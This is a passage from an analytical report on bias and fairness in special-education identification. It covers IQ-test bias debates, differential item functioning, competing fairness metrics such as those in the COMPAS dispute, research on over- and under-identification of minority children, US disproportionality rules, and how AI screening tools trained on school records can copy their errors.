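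**A child cannot be found eligible because of poor teaching or limited English.** A speech-scored test measures how a child reads but not why, although repeated scores during good teaching can help a team judge the cause. Risk scores can mislead the team. Suppose a boy has missed 40 days of school. A model that has learned that absent children do badly will raise his score, even though his absences should make the team ask whether he has simply missed the teaching. A language model could help if the psychologist asked it to list all the evidence in the file for each excluded cause. If asked only to explain the low scores, it may never mention the absences.

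### Does a language model's interpretation count as an assessment?

Some of these rules apply to software that interprets results only if the software is itself an "assessment" or "evaluation material". If it is, a school needs evidence that it is valid for the purpose and must select it in a way that does not discriminate. The regulations define "evaluation" but not "assessment".

The case against treating the model as a test is that it only puts into words the scores a psychologist has already collected, as a textbook or a colleague might help her do. A rule that treated every writing aid as a test would also cover spell-checkers. The law has never required anyone to validate a psychologist's own reasoning, and on this view she adopts the model's text as her own. She remains the qualified professional, and the team must still consider all the evidence carefully.

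The argument for applying these rules to AI software rests on what the software contributes to an evaluation. The regulations define evaluation as the procedures a school uses to decide whether a child has a disability, and the 1975 statute that Judge Grady quoted covered "materials and procedures" as well as tests. A statement that a child's scores fit a learning disability is a finding, even if software drafted it. Misinterpreting scores can also cause serious errors. The two girls named in the Chicago case had normal intelligence and learning disabilities, yet schools kept them for years in what were then called classes for the retarded. A psychologist who re-examined them testified that the uneven pattern in their scores should have suggested a learning disability. Grady concluded that the girls would not have been misplaced if someone had interpreted their results properly.

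The better answer probably depends on the task. The rules for assessments seem irrelevant when a model corrects grammar or shortens a paragraph that a psychologist wrote. When it explains what a pattern of scores means or proposes a category, it is doing the part of the evaluation that went wrong for those two girls, and a school should have evidence that it does that part well. But one product may do both kinds of task within a minute, and the finished report may not show which sentences began as its suggestions.

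## When is a test or a model biased against a group?

Peckham and Grady reached opposite answers partly because Peckham judged the tests by their results and Grady judged them by their questions. People who call a test biased may mean any of four things: the group scores lower on average, some questions are harder for its members than for other children with the same skill, the score overestimates or underestimates their later results, or the school uses an accurate score unfairly. A test can be open to one of these complaints and not the others, so a district that answers one may not have answered the rest.

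### A lower average score

A gap between groups' average scores is the easiest sign of bias to see, but the weakest evidence of it. If a school has had three reading teachers in a year, its first-graders will probably score lower than those at a nearby school, and a good test should show that difference. Equal averages don't mean a test is unbiased either. If one group reads better than another but a speech recognizer mishears its members more often, the two groups' averages can match.

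Travers, in *Testing in Educational Placement*, a background paper for a National Research Council panel on EMR classes, found that lawyers and judges tended to call a test biased if culture or poverty had caused the gap in scores between groups. Testing specialists use the word only for errors in measurement, so a test they call unbiased can accurately measure a difference that injustice caused. The psychologist Janet Helms, in *Defense of Tests Prevents Objective Consideration of Validity and Fairness* (2009), objected that Paul Sackett and two colleagues, in defending tests, had treated the difference between Black and white averages as if it were evidence of validity.

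### Questions that are harder for one group

Test publishers check individual questions for differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that a question is harder for children in one group than for children of the same ability in another. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) dates the term to the 1970s. Publishers cannot observe ability directly, so they usually compare children who have the same total score on the test.

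One way to run the check is logistic regression, which models the chance of a right answer:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃(S × G)

Here p is the chance that a child answers the question correctly, S is the child's total score, and G is 1 for children in the group of interest and 0 for the others. If the question works the same way for both groups, b₂ and b₃ are zero. A negative b₂ means the question is harder for the group at every score. If b₃ is not zero, the disadvantage grows or shrinks as the score rises. The analyst fits the model with and without the two group terms and tests whether they improve the fit by more than chance would. Svetina and Rutkowski (2014) studied a version for large assessments that compare many countries at once, in *Detecting differential item functioning using generalized logistic regression*.

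Suppose white children with a total score of 20 have a 50% chance of correctly answering Grady's question about the color of a ruby, and b₂ is −0.8 while b₃ is zero. Black children with the same total would then have a 31% chance, and an editor should review the question closely.

Studies of IQ tests found few questions like this. Travers reports that most questions showed about the same gap between white children and other groups, and that the exceptions were trivial. But the check can only find questions that are out of line with the rest of the test, so it could miss a bias that most questions share.

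For example, a boy who can read 80% of the words on a speech-scored test of 40 equally hard words should score about 32. If the program rejects a quarter of the words that children with his accent read correctly, he will score about 24. The DIF analysis will then match him with children from the other group who also scored 24 but can read only 60% of the words. The program credits him and them with every word at the same 60% rate, so no word shows DIF, even though he reads much better than they do.

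The check can even flag the wrong words. Suppose the program makes this error on 30 of the words and scores the other 10 correctly. The boy now gets about 18 of the 30 and 8 of the 10, or 26 in total. Children from the other group who score 26 get 65% of each kind right. He does 5 percentage points worse than they do on the 30 misscored words and 15 points better on the other 10. An analyst who dropped the 10 words with the largest DIF would remove the only ones the program scored correctly.

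Travers saw the same gap in the defense of IQ tests, since this kind of analysis would miss a bias that ran through every question. Matching children on something other than the test's own total avoids the problem. This is fairly easy for a speech-scored test, because a person can listen to the recordings. IQ tests have no similar second source for a child's "true" ability, which is one reason the argument over their bias has lasted so long.

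Many AI tools have no test questions to check for differential item functioning (DIF). Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no equivalent of DIF in machine learning and suggested comparing the inputs of people from different groups who receive the same score from a model. For a school risk model, an analyst might check whether English learners with a given score have fewer absences and lower English test results than other pupils with that score. If so, language probably accounts for part of the score that the district attributes to attendance.

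### Forecasts that run too high or too low

A test's forecasts offer evidence from outside the test. Cleary (1968), in *Test Bias*, supplied the model that psychologists still start from. The researcher fits one line to all the children together:

predicted Y = a + bX

X is the test score and Y is a later result, such as a reading score two years on. The test is biased for a group if the line's forecasts for its members are consistently too high or too low. To find out, the researcher lets the group have a line of its own:

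Y = a + bX + cG + d(X × G) + error

If d is zero but c is not, the group's line runs parallel to the others' line, above or below it, and the common forecast is off by the same amount at every score. If d is not zero, the lines have different slopes and the error depends on the score.

Cleary's 1966 report, *Test Bias*, compared SAT scores with grades for Black and white students at three integrated colleges. At the two eastern colleges, the relationship between scores and grades did not differ significantly between the two groups. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

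A forecast that is too low can keep a student out of a college, and in special education it can lead a school to label a child as disabled. Suppose the common line forecasts a third-grade reading score of 60 for every first-grader who gets 50 on a screener. If English learners who got 50 go on to average 68, the school has been flagging too many of them. If they average 52, the forecast was too generous to the group, and the school has been missing children who needed help.

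### What the psychologists disagreed about

The psychologist Arthur Jensen argued in a 1980 book that bias was not a significant factor in mental testing of Americans who grew up speaking English, though he accepted that tests could be biased against bilingual children. Cecil Reynolds, another psychologist, reviewed the later studies and also found little predictive bias. Whether a test is biased in this sense is a separate question from why Black and white average scores differ, because a test could forecast grades equally well for both groups whatever had caused the gap. Jensen had speculated in 1969 that genes partly explained the gap, but Travers cites a review that found the evidence from racially mixed ancestry easier to explain by environment.

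Recent work mostly supports the narrower claim about forecasts. *Differential Relationships Between WISC-IV and WIAT-II Scales* (Konold and Canivez, 2010) used IQ scores to predict achievement test scores for 550 children, and 25 of its 30 comparisons by race, sex and parents' education showed no significant difference. The main IQ score correlated with total achievement at 0.89 for Black children and 0.80 for white children, the reverse of the pattern that had impressed Peckham. However, the sample had only 86 Black children and the threshold for significance was strict, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. *Examination of differential effects of cognitive abilities on reading and mathematics achievement* (Hajovsky and Chesnut, 2022) took parents' education into account in a sample of 3,127 children and found two differences, both between Asian and white children.

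The evidence was more limited for the children in *Larry P.* Travers found only three studies that gave full prediction results for school-age children. Two showed minor differences, and their predictions were often too high for Black children. The third, by the sociologist Jane Mercer, found that IQ scores predicted lower grades than Black and Hispanic children scoring below the mid-70s actually earned. Schools were considering EMR placement for children in that range. Travers treated Mercer's result with caution because scores and grades varied less in these groups than among white children. He also suspected that researchers' testers were better trained and less hurried than school psychologists, so studies could find less bias than existed in ordinary schools.

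Hilliard, the expert witness in *Larry P.*, thought the defenders had proved something of little use. In *The Ideology of Intelligence and I.Q. Magic in Education* (1979), he argued that IQ tests and school grades rest on similar questions, so it is no surprise that they correlate. He also pointed out that the studies assume all children received the same teaching. If bad schools lower a group's scores on both the IQ test and the later achievement test, the group's results can fall on the same line as everyone else's, and Cleary's check finds no bias.

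Konold and Canivez, who are among the defenders, acknowledge that their achievement test may itself work differently for different groups. The children in their study also took both tests at about the same time, so the study did not forecast later achievement. Travers wrote that if grades understate what minority children have learned, even a perfect forecast of those grades would not justify the test. Hilliard overreached when he suggested that the correlation would disappear if researchers controlled for teaching, since he cited only a few sources. Helms asked whether the tests measure the same thing across cultures. In *A Remedy for the Black-White Test-Score Disparity*, she denied having asked for test questions with more social content, which most such tests already had.

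The critics' point matters more for an eligibility team than for a college. A forecast can be right about a badly taught child, who probably will read poorly next year and does need help. But IDEA bars a team from finding a child eligible if poor teaching is the deciding factor. When a test forecasts low scores equally well for badly taught and dyslexic children, the team can't use it to tell them apart. Hilliard opened his paper with a remark made that year by Jensen, who did most to defend the tests against the charge of bias: "I don't see any point in I.Q. testing in schools."

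Unequal forecasts don't prove that a test is flawed, either. Hajovsky and Chesnut conclude that when groups differ in average ability, some difference in prediction is inevitable even if the test measures every group equally well. One reason is that chance affects every test score. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.8, which means that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between children, and that group A averages 100 and group B averages 90. The best estimate of a child's real level lies a fifth of the way back from the score to the group's average. For a child who scores 95, that is 96 in group A and 94 in group B. A single prediction line for both groups will therefore give forecasts that are slightly too high for group B and slightly too low for group A, even though the test measures both groups equally well.

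### A valid score, unfairly used

Even if a test passes all these checks, a school can still use its scores indefensibly. Peckham distinguished schools from employers, who have a legitimate interest in picking the people who will perform best. A public school has to teach every child, so a prediction that a child will do badly in an ordinary class is not by itself a reason to remove the child. Travers argued that a school would need to show that children with low scores learn more in the separate class.

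Even good forecasts are often wrong about individual children. Travers reports that when IQ and grades have a correlation of 0.6, a child in the lowest tenth on the IQ test has a 46% chance of finishing in the bottom fifth of the class and a 17% chance of finishing in the top half. Reading screeners raise the same concern. Few people would object if a district used an accurate score to give children extra phonics practice. But if it used the same score to put them in a slow group for the rest of elementary school, the district's rule would be unfair, and recalibrating the software would not fix it.

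### The old debate in new terms

Once a school uses a score to sort children, it can count each group's errors. Between 1966 and 1976, researchers including Darlington, Cole, Linn, and Petersen and Novick wrote down several rules for doing so, though not all of them endorsed their own rules. Machine-learning researchers arrived at nearly the same rules after 2011, and Hutchinson and Mitchell matched the later rules to the earlier ones.

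| What must be equal across groups | Testing literature | Machine-learning name |
|---|---|---|
| Share of children flagged | Darlington, 1971 (roughly) | Demographic parity |
| Sensitivity | Cole, 1973 | Equality of opportunity |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Equalized odds |
| Positive predictive value | Linn, 1973 | Predictive parity |

The first round of work on these rules largely stopped after 1976. Darlington had already shown that several of them contradict each other except in special cases, and none had won general agreement. Cole wrote in 2001 that the results had been disappointing. The second round became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated high-risk far more often than white defendants who did not reoffend.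 The company that made COMPAS answered that its high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both races.

Both were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) reported false-alarm rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and attributed the difference to the base rates in the data, 51% and 39%. Because the base rates differed, a program whose ratings were equally trustworthy for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

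### Why the rules conflict

The same arithmetic applies to a reading screener. Suppose the screener from the earlier example has the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (85%) in two groups of 1,000 children. In group A, 20% of the children have a reading disability, and in group B, 10% do, as in the earlier example. The tool is fair by the standard of equal error rates, but 57% of the flagged children in group A have the disability, compared with 37% in group B.

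Now suppose the vendor adjusts the tool for each group until half of all flags are right in both, keeping the sensitivity at 80%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children with the disability | 200 | 100 |
| Children without it | 800 | 900 |
| **Equal error rates:** correct flags | 160 | 80 |
| False flags | 120 | 135 |
| Positive predictive value | 57% | 37% |
| **Equal predictive values:** correct flags | 160 | 80 |
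| False flags | 160 | 80 |
| Share of children without the disability whom the tool flags | 20% | 9% |

A flag now means the same thing in both groups, but a child without a disability is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

No better adjustment exists. Chouldechova (2017), in a longer paper of the same title, gives an equation that ties the quantities together, and it follows from counting. In a group with base rate p, the tool correctly flags sensitivity × p of all the children. If the predictive value is PPV, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the share of children without the disability, 1 − p, gives:

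false-flag rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same predictive value, only the first bracket, the ratio of disabled to non-disabled children, can differ. It is 1/4 for a base rate of 20% and 1/9 for a base rate of 10%, so the false-flag rates must differ in the same proportion. Letting the sensitivity vary instead doesn't solve the problem here, because keeping the predictive value at 50% and the false-flag rate at 15% in both groups would require the tool to find 60% of the disabled children in group A and an impossible 135% of those in group B.

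The conflict also applies to models that give each child a probability without flagging anyone. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions. The first is calibration: of the children to whom the model gives a 30% risk, 30% have the disability, in each group. The other two are that children with the disability get the same average score, y, in both groups, and that children without it get the same average score, x, in both groups. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so

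(1 − p)x + py = p

In group A this becomes x = (1 − y) ÷ 4, and in group B it becomes x = (1 − y) ÷ 9. Both equations can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the model gives every disabled child a score of 100% and every other child zero. At least one of the three conditions must fail unless the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

The true base rates may be the same across groups, and the recorded ones may differ because schools misjudged some children. But the checks use the recorded rates, so the conflict would still appear in every calculation a district could make.

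The proof still holds if a district uses different cut scores for different groups, although the district can then choose which measure to equalize. From 1981, American employment services did something similar, ranking job applicants only against others of their own ethnic group. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The ban applied to employment, but it suggests that the public might object if a school district set separate cut scores for Black and white first-graders.

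### Which measure at which stage

People have to make the choice because the proofs do not settle it, and the sensible choice depends on what happens to a flagged child. Chouldechova restricted her analysis of unequal harm to cases where a high-risk rating leads to a heavier penalty, and noted that in some programs the same rating leads to help. In special education, being flagged can harm a child or help them.

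At screening, sensitivity should come first, because a miss usually harms a child more than a false flag does. If a screener finds 80% of the disabled children in one group and 60% in another, disabled children in the second group are more likely to miss out on help. A district should worry about that gap well before it worries about predictive values of 57% and 37%, though the difference in predictive value still matters to parents and affects the evaluation budget. A false flag does little harm only while everyone treats it as a reason to evaluate the child. If the school reports the flag as a finding in the evaluation, the error does much more harm.

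When software suggests a disability category, evaluators should first compare how often children without the disability get the label in each group. They should then compare predictive value, because a psychologist will tend to give the same suggestion the same weight for every child. Suppose a suggestion of emotional disturbance is right for 70% of white boys and 40% of Black boys. A psychologist who has learned from experience with white boys to trust it will trust it too much for Black boys. If the two measures conflict, the false-label rate should probably take priority, because the team has other evidence with which to correct a weak suggestion, while the child has no such protection against a wrong label. Sensitivity still matters, because wrongly denied children lose services.

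Petersen and Novick wanted to drop the fairness rules and weigh costs openly. In the simplest version, a school should flag a child when the chance of a disability exceeds

cost of a false flag ÷ (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

If missing a child is nine times as bad as a false flag, the school should flag every child with a risk above 10%. If a false label is three times as bad as a miss, the team should act on the software's suggestion only if the risk is above 75%. The same threshold applies to every group, even though error rates can then differ between groups. This method has the advantage of making a district state how bad it thinks each mistake is, but a family may weigh the mistakes differently, and the method relies on risk estimates that are accurate for every group.

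### Equally bad for everyone

Error rates can also be equal across groups and still be high. A program that flagged half of all children at random would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 50% in every group, and so would satisfy equalized odds. A vendor could also close a gap between groups by making the tool worse. If a screener finds 80% of the disabled children in one group and 60% in another, raising the cutoff for the first group until the screener finds only 60% there too would close the gap. In group A above, that would mean missing 80 children instead of 40, without helping anyone in group B.

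Equal results for large groups can also hide differences within them, as Chouldechova warned. Suppose that among 100 Black children with a reading disability, the screener finds 54 of the 60 boys and 26 of the 40 girls. Its sensitivity for Black children is 80%, the same as for white children, but it misses one boy in ten and about one girl in three. Checking smaller groups would reveal this difference, but the samples shrink quickly. A district with only 12 Black girls known to have a reading disability can't reliably estimate a miss rate for them. A vendor with a million recordings probably can, if someone has established which of those children had a reading disability.

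## Are some groups identified too often or too rarely, and what would a model learn from the records?

Every fairness measure depends on a reference standard, and for most tools the easiest one to use is the school's record of which children it found eligible. Researchers in the United States have argued since the 1960s about whether schools identify too many Black and Hispanic children for special education or too few. A model trained on the schools' records will copy their mistakes along with their sound decisions.

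### Counts that showed too many

The early worry concerned classes for the mildly retarded, like those in *Larry P.* Lloyd Dunn, a special education researcher, estimated in *Special Education for the Mildly Retarded* (1968) that 60% to 80% of the pupils came from what he called low-status backgrounds, including Black, Native American, Mexican American and Puerto Rican families. That was one expert's judgement, but *School Segregation and Racial Gaps in Special Education Identification* (Elder, Figlio and colleagues, 2019) lists studies from 1968 to 2000 that consistently showed schools identifying Black students at higher rates than white students.

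The usual measure is the risk ratio, which is one group's rate of identification divided by the rate for all other children. Suppose a district has 1,000 Black pupils and 4,000 others, and has found 150 of the Black pupils (15%) and 400 of the others (10%) eligible. The risk ratio for Black pupils is 15 ÷ 10, or 1.5. In a rare category, a few children can change the ratio a lot. If 20 of the Black pupils and 20 of the others are classified as having an intellectual disability, the rates are 2% and 0.5%, and the ratio is 4.

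A ratio of two groups' identification rates can't show whether a district made mistakes. Suppose a district has identified 150 of its 1,000 Black pupils as having a disability. If 10% of those 1,000 pupils actually have one, the district has wrongly labelled at least 50. If 20% do, it has missed at least 50.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government, convened two panels on the question. The 1982 panel, for which Travers wrote his background paper, concluded that a higher rate is a problem when the assessment is invalid or the teaching in the special class is poor, not just because it is higher. The 2002 panel found that minority children more often started school needing help, because of factors such as low birth weight and lead exposure, and that weaker schools then added to the need.

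*Unproven Links* (Skiba and colleagues, 2005) used district data from one state to test whether poverty explained the racial gap in identification. Race still predicted identification after controlling for poverty. But district averages can't show whether a school treats two similar children differently, and studies of individual children soon reached the opposite conclusion.

### Comparing children with the same scores

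For *Minorities Are Disproportionately Underrepresented in Special Education* (2015), Paul Morgan and colleagues used a national survey that followed children from kindergarten to the end of middle school. They compared children who were alike in achievement, behavior and family circumstances. According to *The assignment and distribution of the dyslexia label*, they found that schools were less likely to identify minority children than otherwise similar white, English-speaking children. The pattern held for learning disabilities, speech or language impairments, intellectual disabilities, health impairments and emotional disturbance.

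The group repeated the analysis in 2017 with much larger national samples, one of 183,570 students. The gap appeared in elementary, middle and high school and at every level of achievement, according to the abstract as reprinted on the blog Education Research Report (2017). Other researchers found a similar gap in younger children. In *Examining the Relationship Between Community Resources and Early Disability Identification*, Black and Hispanic children were about 41% less likely than similar white children to have an identified disability by kindergarten.

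Morgan has since published several updates with Eric Hengyu Hu. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Learning Disabilities Identification in U.S. Elementary Schools* (2026) uses 2003 to 2022 results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to samples of pupils. The University at Albany, where Morgan works, reports that the two found that schools identified learning disabilities too rarely among students of color, English learners and girls, that the gap has narrowed, and that there was no sign of over-identification in these groups. The university's *New Publication Highlights Disparities in Autism Identification* describes similar gaps they found for autism.

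In an article that Spill republished, the researchers say that their autism analysis of these national test data leaves out children who could not take the reading test even with accommodations. Any analysis of the same test would probably exclude many children with intellectual disabilities, the category with the strongest evidence of over-identification.

In *Risks and Consequences of Oversimplifying Educational Inequities* (2016), a reply to the 2015 paper, Skiba, Kozleski and others questioned whether the survey's sample could support such a broad conclusion. They also argued that the paper overlooked much of what earlier work had shown about how disparities vary by place and category. In *NAEd Urges U.S. Department of Education to Reconsider Its Decision* (2025), the National Academy of Education, a body of education scholars, still describes over-identification in certain categories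 as part of a long history.

### Why achievement is the crux

Researchers disagree mostly about whether to compare all the children in two groups or only children with the same test scores. An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Each group has 1,000 children, every disabled child reads badly, and the schools identify exactly the right children.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
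| Children who read badly | 100 | 300 |
| Of these, children with a disability (all identified) | 50 | 75 |
| Identified, as a share of the whole group | 5% | 7.5% |
| Identified, as a share of children who read badly | 50% | 25% |

The schools made no mistakes, but group B's risk ratio of 1.5 looks like over-identification. Among children with the same scores, schools are half as likely to identify a child from group B, which looks like under-identification. This gap arises because group B has more children who read badly for reasons that do not make a child eligible, such as poor teaching.

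Now suppose that half of the poor readers in group B have a disability, as in group A. Schools have then missed 75 of 150 disabled children, and the comparison by scores shows a serious failure that the risk ratio did not. Morgan's reading is right, and his critics are wrong, to the extent that a low score means the same thing in both groups. Test scores can't settle this because they don't show what caused a low score.

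Morgan's 2017 result is some evidence against the critics' view. If poor teaching explained the whole gap, one would expect the gap to be concentrated among the weakest readers, but it appeared at every level of achievement. On the other side, Elder and colleagues point out that special education can itself change a child's scores. A child who improves with good help will look, in a later comparison, like one who hardly needed the label. Elder and colleagues therefore tried to measure need without using scores.

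### Florida's birth records

Elder and colleagues linked school records to the birth certificates of children born in Florida between 1992 and 2002, and analyzed about 869,000 who were in the state's public schools in both kindergarten and fourth grade. The certificates gave them facts that no school could have influenced, such as birth weight, complications at delivery and the mother's education. They worked out how these facts predicted special education among white children, then applied the same pattern to each Black and Hispanic child. The gap they report is

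unexplained gap = actual rate − rate predicted from white children's pattern

In kindergarten, schools had identified 9.0% of Black children, compared with a predicted 12.5%. By fourth grade, Black and white children had about the same raw rate, so the risk ratio would have raised no concern. But the rate for Black children, roughly 15.7%, was still 2.3 percentage points below the prediction. The fourth-grade rate for Hispanic children was 1.1 points below the prediction.

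By contrast, schools identified intellectual disability more often in Black fourth-graders than in similar white children. For every 100 Black fourth-graders with that label, about 44 would not have had it if schools had identified both groups at the same rate. The old complaint that schools put too many Black children in classes for the "retarded" and the newer complaint that schools miss their learning disabilities can therefore both be true of one state in the same year.

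The direction of the gap also depended on a school's racial and ethnic makeup. A Black fourth-grader was 3.8 percentage points more likely than a similar white child to be in special education in schools where fewer than 10% of pupils were Black or Hispanic, and 5.3 points less likely in schools where more than 90% were. Specific learning disability accounted for much of this change. There was little sign of it in autism and physical disabilities, which leave less to judgement. Nationally, about 70% of Black students attend schools where most pupils are not white, according to Education Next's *Segregation and Racial Gaps in Special Education*. If Florida is typical, far more Black children attend schools that under-identify them than schools that over-identify them.

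Tight budgets do not seem to explain why heavily minority schools do not identify more children. Gifted programs also cost money, and the researchers found that those schools placed more children in them than predicted. Family poverty at the school level explained much of the pattern for Hispanic children but not for Black children. Two explanations remain. Teachers may judge children against their classmates, so that a weak reader stands out only where most pupils read well, or they may pay closer attention to a child whose race differs from that of the other pupils. The slightly higher rates for white children in heavily minority schools fit the second explanation better.

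The study cannot show which children needed help. It uses white children's identification as the benchmark, so if schools identify white children too often, it overstates the shortfall for Black children. The birth certificates also don't record what happened to a family after the birth.

### England shows the same dependence on the school

The English data support the idea that schools compare a child with classmates. *Specific Learning Difficulties* (2026), led by Johny Daniel of Durham University, covered about 540,000 pupils in Year 6, when children are 10 or 11, in 14,800 schools. England uses "specific learning difficulty" for roughly what IDEA calls a specific learning disability. Freeman reports in *Major study reveals inequalities in spotting learning difficulties in school pupils* that schools with high average attainment were more likely than schools with low attainment to identify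 a child with the same scores. Pupils who spoke English as an additional language had substantially lower odds of being identified than classmates with equal scores in reading or maths. So did girls, and boys had about twice the odds of girls with similar maths results.

A co-author, Steve Strand, said the variation between primary schools was "huge" and the team could not account for much of it. Money probably explains some of it, because families often pay for private assessments. These can cost hundreds of pounds, according to Daniel in *Why some children with learning difficulties get identified*.

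Older English research found a split between categories similar to Florida's. *What individual, family, and school factors influence the identification* describes a study in which schools were more likely to identify Pakistani pupils with mild learning disabilities, which the researchers attributed to poverty. *The assignment and distribution of the dyslexia label* describes another study, which found that, after accounting for gender and poverty, Pakistani pupils were less likely than white pupils to have a specific learning difficulty.

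Daniel adds that English schools identify fewer than 2% of pupils with a specific learning difficulty, while international estimates run from 5% to 10%. Reading skill is continuous and the estimates depend on where researchers set the cutoff, so the shortfall is partly a matter of definition. But if the 5% estimate is right, at least three in five of these children are missing from the records.

### The federal rule on disproportionality

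The US government uses the raw ratio. Congress first required states to address racial disparities in special education in 1997, and it tied funding to the requirement in 2004. States set their own methods for identifying disparities. According to America First Policy Institute's *Getting DEI out of IDEA* (2026), the Government Accountability Office found in 2013 that states had flagged only 2% of districts, half of them in five states.

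The Department of Education responded with a rule now called Equity in IDEA, which it proposed in *Assistance to States for the Education of Children With Disabilities* (2016) and finished later that year. Each state must calculate risk ratios for every district each year in 14 categories covering identification, placement and discipline. The state chooses a reasonable threshold and the minimum number of children for a calculation. A district above the threshold has "significant disproportionality" and must review its policies and reserve 15% of its main federal special education grant for early help and for fixing the causes. K-12 Dive reports that the first Trump administration tried to postpone the rule, a parents' group sued, and the rule took full effect in 2019. According to department data cited by the site, states flagged twice as many districts in 2020–21 as in 2018–19, though still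 only about 5% of districts nationwide.

California flagged the Santa Barbara district under the rule three years in a row because Hispanic students there were three times as likely to have a learning disability label, according to Educating All Learners Alliance's *Why Tracking Racial Disparities in Special Education Still Matters*.

Because the rule uses a raw ratio, it makes no allowance for differences in need and rarely catches a district that identifies too few minority children. Suppose a district of Black and white pupils identifies 4% of its Black pupils and 10% of its white pupils. The ratio is 0.4 for Black pupils and 2.5 for white pupils. Both are below a threshold of 3, so the district doesn't have to act.

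It also gives districts a reason to change labels instead of practices. Florida's threshold in 2010–11 was 3.5. In the example above, where 20 Black pupils and 20 others had the label of intellectual disability, the district could lower its ratio from 4 to 3.4 by removing the label from three Black pupils. Elder and colleagues warn that districts could respond by withholding services from children who would benefit. But without any count, people outside the district might not notice a disparity. The Education Law Center's *Federal Oversight of Racial Disproportionality in Special Education* (2026) argues for strong federal monitoring but acknowledges that there is little evidence on what reduces disparities.

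### What Washington changed and proposed in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the Department of Education proposed to stop collecting disproportionality information in states' annual applications for IDEA money. It said this would reduce paperwork, according to Disability Scoop's *Ed Department Plans To Scale Back IDEA Data Collection* (2025). States would still have had to calculate the ratios and act on them, but they would no longer have had to report changes to their thresholds or minimum group sizes in a document open to public comment, as Education Week's *A Small Change in Special Ed. Rules Could Affect Equity, Accountability* (2025) explains. Such changes matter because a state that raises its minimum group size can stop examining a small district altogether.

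The department published a further notice in January 2026, and a group of states objected in a February letter that the California Attorney General (2026) posted. By July the department had announced that it would propose amending the Equity in IDEA rule itself in August, without saying how, K-12 Dive reported. Losen, who has long studied the disparities, expected the change to harm children. Morgan told the same reporter that his group had repeatedly failed to find the over-identification that the rule exists to correct.

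An amendment binds states only after the department publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule, and IDEA itself requires states to track these disparities even without the 2016 rule. But the department has already removed other protections. In July 2026 it repealed its rule against school policies with unequal effects, so it now treats a policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). On December 3 it announced the withdrawal of 118 guidance documents, many of them on including special education students and students of color, according to Modan's *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* (2026).

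For a district that buys an AI tool, the ratio is still worth calculating even if Morgan is right about the ratio's flaws. The district can't tell much about whether the tool is biased from a ratio of 1.5, but a jump from 1.5 to 2.5 in the year after the tool arrives is a good reason to examine it, since the children's real needs are unlikely to have changed that fast.

### A perfect copy of flawed records

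Suppose two groups each have 1,000 children, including 100 with a disability. Schools recorded a disability for 80 of these children in group A and 40 in group B, and did not label any other child as disabled. A company trains a model on the records and compares it with another model that identifies every disabled child.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly disabled | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded as disabled | 80 | 40 |
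| **Copying model:** flags | 80 | 40 |
| Sensitivity, checked against the records | 100% | 100% |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| **Ideal model:** flags | 100 | 100 |
| Positive predictive value, checked against the records | 80% | 40% |
| True positive predictive value | 100% | 100% |

When checked against the records, the copying model makes no errors, so it satisfies every fairness measure that compares errors. Yet it still misses 60 disabled children in group B. The ideal model looks worse because it appears to raise 20 false alarms in group A and 60 in group B, and an auditor who trusted the records would conclude that it over-flags group B. A company that chose between the two on this evidence would sell the copying model, even if everyone acted in good faith.

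Real records include children who were wrongly labelled, and a model trained on them copies those errors. A model trained on Florida's records could learn to overlook Black children with learning disabilities and to over-flag Black children for intellectual disability. A model trained on Texas records from the years of the 8.5% target would learn the decisions schools made under an illegal limit.

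The best-known case comes from health care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a program that helped health systems choose patients for extra care. The program did not use race. It predicted each patient's cost for the next year as a stand-in for illness, and its cost predictions were about equally good for Black and white patients. But health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

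An eligibility record has the same defect as the cost figure, because it measures what an institution did for a child, not what the child needed. In the health case, the disparity fell by 84% when the researchers retrained the program to predict a mix of illness and cost. They could do this because the patients' diagnoses and test results gave them a second measure of need. Schools seldom have comparable data for a child whom no one has evaluated.

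### Leaving race out of the model

Keeping race, sex and language out of a model's inputs may not avoid the problem, because other inputs, called proxies, carry the same information. A school's name, a postcode or a home-language survey can each be a proxy.

Researchers fit models to special education records to study disparities, and their results indicate what a company's model would learn. In Florida, an otherwise identical Black fourth-grader was about 9 percentage points less likely to have a disability label in a school where more than 90% of pupils were Black or Hispanic than in one where fewer than 10% were. A model can learn most of that difference from the child's school alone. If it gave the child in the mostly white school a 20% chance of having a disability, it might give the other child 11%, and a cut score of 15% would flag only the first.

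The English result for maths works the same way. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a girl with a given maths score has a 4% chance of a label, her odds are 4 to 96. A boy with the same score has double those odds, which is a chance of about 7.7%. A model with a cut score of 5% would flag the boy but not the girl. Removing sex from the inputs would help only if no other input revealed it, and records of behavior incidents might well reveal it, since Daniel suggests that struggling boys are more likely to act out.

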